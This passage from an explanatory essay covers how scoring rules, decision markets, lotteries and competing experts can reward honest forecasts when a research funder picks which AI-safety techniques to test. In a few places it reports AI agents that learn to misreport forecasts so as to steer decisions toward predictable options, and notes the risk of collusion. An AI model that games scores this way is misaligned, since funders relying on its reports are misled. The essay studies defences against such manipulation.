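Changing to another familiar score doesn't help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm that uses the logarithmic score. One action has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 25% chance. An expert who reports 20% for the first gets the second chosen and lowers their expected penalty from 0.69 to 0.56.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always follows the forecasts in a fixed way, no score can make honesty about every option strictly better than lying. But they also found a score that works for the option chosen. It amounts to adding a bonus of 1 for every success to the Brier score. If q is the forecast for the chosen technique, the expert gets 1 − (1 − q)² if it succeeds and −q² if it fails, where higher is now better. An honest expert who believes the chance is p expects to get

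p(1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − p)p² = p².

This is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B, so the expert now wants the funder to choose A. The forecast for B could still be any number below 50%, but a funder making only this one choice doesn't need it to be accurate.

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extended these results to every rule for choosing between options, including rules that choose at random. It showed that a score can strictly reward honesty about all the options if each always has some chance of being chosen.

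The success bonus stops working in a decision market, where experts change a shared forecast one after another and each earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher forecast chance of making a profit. The market's forecast is 67% for solar and 40% for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 33% chance. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also lowers the wind forecast to zero, the company chooses solar and the expert earns the reward for correcting the solar forecast. Othman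 and Sandholm showed that no score prevents this kind of manipulation when the company always chooses the option with the highest forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a market can strictly reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

### Giving every technique a chance

Randomising alone doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the funder tries the technique with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. With the ordinary Brier score, the honest expert expects 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.234. The expert who says 5% for A expects 0.126, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

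The remedy is to divide the score for the technique tried by its chance of being tried, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting. If φ is the chance of trying a technique and S is its expected score, that technique contributes

φ × (S / φ) = S

to the expert's expected total. The chance cancels out, so the total is the same as if the funder had tested every technique and added up the scores. Steering the choice no longer changes the expected total, and a proper score makes honesty the best strategy for each technique.

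| Forecast for A | Expected contribution from A | Expected contribution from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

Chen, Kash and colleagues compare the funder to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the others, unless marks on the less likely questions count for proportionally more. They also point out that the funder can read the forecasts before setting each technique's chance of being tried, and can then favour the best one, as long as the experts trust that every technique will have some chance.

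But random choices are worse on average, and dividing scores by a small probability makes them very noisy. The table shows the results when the expert is honest.

| Chance of trying A and B | Chance that the technique tried succeeds | Standard deviation of the score | Largest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 30% | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| 90% and 10% | 46% | 0.78 | 8.1 |
| 99% and 1% | 49.6% | 2.55 | 81 |

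With a 90/10 split, the funder's success rate is 4 percentage points lower than if it always chose A. The standard deviation of the score is about three times the 0.24 that the funder would get from testing both techniques. A 99/1 split almost eliminates the loss in success rate but makes the score vary much more. If B is selected, which has a 1% chance of happening, and then succeeds, the honest expert receives a penalty of 81 for having correctly said 10%.

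*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the weighted scores into contracts that experts can buy. If B has a 10% chance of being tried, its contract pays £10 if the funder tries B and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. An expert who believes B has a 10% chance of succeeding if tried values the contract at 0.1 × 0.1 × £10 = 10p, so the price in pounds can still be read as a probability. Experts who buy contracts can't lose more than they paid, so no buyer owes more money after an unlucky draw.

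The same weighting corrects the bias in the results. Suppose a funder who follows Forecaster 2 tests one technique, choosing B with a 60% chance and each of the others with a 10% chance. The funder divides the tested technique's squared error by the chance of choosing it, and then by five, the number of techniques. The estimate is 98 if the funder tests A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C, D or E. Weighted by their chances, these average 0.1 × 98 + 0.6 × 1.33 = 10.6, which equals Forecaster 2's mean squared error on all five techniques. But no single test gives an estimate near 10.6, so a funder would need many rounds before the average became reliable.

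Following the forecasts every time may do less damage than the theory suggests. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated AI agents that each saw part of the evidence about two options and learned to maximise their scores. When the choice was random and the scores were weighted, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the option with the highest forecast was always chosen, they learned to manipulate the choice, but the decisions were often surprisingly good. The simulation was very simple, so it is weak evidence about human experts or more capable AI models.

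### What the alternatives require

Several other methods let the funder choose the best technique every time, but each needs something that the funder may not have.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Pay the expert a share of the benefit | A measure of the benefit, and an expert who can't profit from failure |
| Compensate the expert for a personal interest | Knowledge of how much the expert gains from each decision |
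| Score forecasts of a proxy | A proxy result for every technique, including those not chosen |
| Pay experts the difference between their scores | At least two experts with the same information who don't collude |

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from special cases, giving or selling the expert shares in the project is the only way to reward both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast for it. Suppose a funder offers 100 shares that each pay £1 if the chosen technique succeeds, at prices rising evenly from £0 to £1. An expert who gives the technique a 50% chance buys the 50 cheapest shares, which reveals that belief. If the expert gives A a 50% chance and B a 10% chance, the expected profit is about £12.50 if the funder chooses A and 50p if the funder chooses B, so the expert recommends A. This scheme is equivalent to the Brier score with a success bonus, since the expected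 reward under both is proportional to the square of the probability of success.

With shares, the funder can learn only the expected benefit of the recommended technique. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that rewarding the expert for forecasting anything more, such as the variance of the benefit, would again encourage the expert to recommend techniques whose results are easy to predict. The funder must also be able to value every outcome. For a technique that reduces deception but makes a model less useful, that could be harder than making the forecast.

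*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) deals with experts who care which decision is made. In one example, a mayor uses a rain forecast to choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the forecaster gains £50 when the mayor books the hall, the mayor can deduct £50 from the forecaster's pay in that case and then apply a proper score. The same approach could work for a researcher whose own technique is one of the candidates, but the funder would have to know how much the grant is worth to that researcher. It also doesn't solve the problem of missing results, because it assumes that the outcome will be known whatever the decision, as it is with rain, and a funder doesn't find out whether a rejected technique would have worked.

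*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) solves that problem by scoring forecasts of something the funder observes for every option. A laboratory could run a cheap test of every technique on a small model, score the experts on those results, and pay for a full test of only the best technique. The choice of which technique to test fully then doesn't affect anyone's score.

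But a weak proxy gives experts less incentive to forecast honestly. In their simulations, a signal is positive two thirds of the time if an option is good and one third of the time if it is bad. An honest expert would then forecast a 50% chance of a positive signal for A and 37% for B, so a gap of 40 percentage points in their chances of success becomes a gap of 13 in the forecasts. Pretending that A has only a 5% chance of success would worsen the expert's expected Brier score by 0.0225, a ninth of the penalty if the funder scored the forecast against A's real result.

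### Using one expert to keep another honest

Hudson proposes paying each expert the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores, as in the competitive scoring rules above. If two honest experts agree, getting the funder to choose a more predictable technique improves both their scores equally, so neither earns more.

Suppose both experts know that A has a 50% chance and B has a 10% chance, and the funder uses the higher of the two forecasts for each technique. If one expert says 5% for A, the other's honest 50% still gets A chosen, and the first expert scores 0.20 worse than the second. If both say 5%, the funder chooses B and their scores are equal. But either expert could then say 50% for A, get A chosen and beat the other by 0.20, so they will both keep saying 5% only if they collude. Hudson proves that, under these assumptions, the funder will choose the best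 technique. In simple experiments, training AI models on the difference in scores made their predictions more accurate and could remove manipulation they had already learned.

The proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities. If they don't, an expert can gain by steering the funder towards techniques that the other expert misjudges. Suppose both experts give A a 50% chance, but the first correctly gives B 10% while the second wrongly gives it 45%. The funder averages the two forecasts and chooses the technique with the higher average. If both experts are honest, the funder chooses A, by 50% to 27.5%, and the experts score equally. If the first expert says 0% for A, A's average falls to 25% and the funder chooses B. The first expert's honest 10% for B then scores better than the second's 45%, by 0.12 on average.

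Two copies of the same AI model are more likely to meet this assumption than two people, because they can have the same information. But if they also share a mistaken belief, both will expect to gain by reporting it, and the difference in their scores will not reveal the error.

Experts can also check whether the funder is asking the right question. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its old software.

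| Outcome | Value | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is better, with an expected value of 7.60 against 7.45 for the new software. But if the company asks only for the chances of success and failure, and values each at the average of its two outcomes, the new software looks better, by 7.75 to 7.40, even though every forecast is accurate. A laboratory could make a similar mistake by asking whether a technique will cause any failures, without separating trivial ones from serious ones.

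Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably make a single expert provide the simplest set of outcomes that the decision needs. Their method instead uses two experts who have the same beliefs. It rewards the first for keeping the list of outcomes short and the second for splitting an outcome in a way that changes the decision. The first expert then does best by including every distinction that affects the decision and no others. This method only produces the list of outcomes to forecast, so the funder still needs one of the other methods to get honest forecasts.

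### What a research funder could apply

The easiest change is to pay every forecaster according to the difference between their score and the others' average, instead of giving a prize only to the top scorer. This costs no more and requires no lottery. Hiring only the best forecaster creates the same incentive as a prize for the top scorer, so a funder who plans to hire this way should collect as many results as possible first.

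A funder with many grants can also award a few by lottery. UK AISI, for example, could have given 54 of its 60 grants to the shortlisted applications with the highest forecasts and drawn the other six at random from the remaining 47. Each of those 47 would have had a 13% chance, so the funder would multiply the scores for forecasts on the six it drew by about eight. If it instead drew six from the roughly 750 applications outside the top 54, the multiplier would be more than 120, and a single result could decide who looked like the best forecaster. The shortlist must not depend on the forecasts, because forecasters could then keep a technique from ever being tried by giving it a very low forecast.

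Choosing at random does less harm in research than in most other decisions. Hudson objects that decision-makers often can't commit to taking a bad action at random, which is a serious problem if the action is to deploy an unsafe model. But a laboratory can randomise which techniques it tests and still deploy only those that work. With half-hour training runs like Chen, Wen and Kirchner's, a few random tests would take little time, and some might reveal good techniques that every forecaster had underestimated.

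If the funder can afford only one test and has one expert, a bonus for success is better than a lottery. It gives the expert a reason to recommend the best technique, and the funder can follow that advice every time. The bonus should depend on a result that the expert can't influence. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers AI systems that read an adviser's report and later judge whether the advice was good. If the judgment can change the payment by at most £100, and the report can shift the probabilities of the possible judgments by at most 5 percentage points, the adviser's incentive to be honest falls by at most 2 × £100 × 0.05 = £10. The funder can avoid this loss by having someone who hasn't seen the forecasts measure the results.

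These precautions matter for AI forecasters too, even if nobody trains them to manipulate decisions. Hudson notes that selecting between models by their scores can have the same effect as training on the score. If a laboratory tests the techniques that each of many models recommended, and keeps the model with the best Brier score, it may end up with one that recommends techniques certain to fail.
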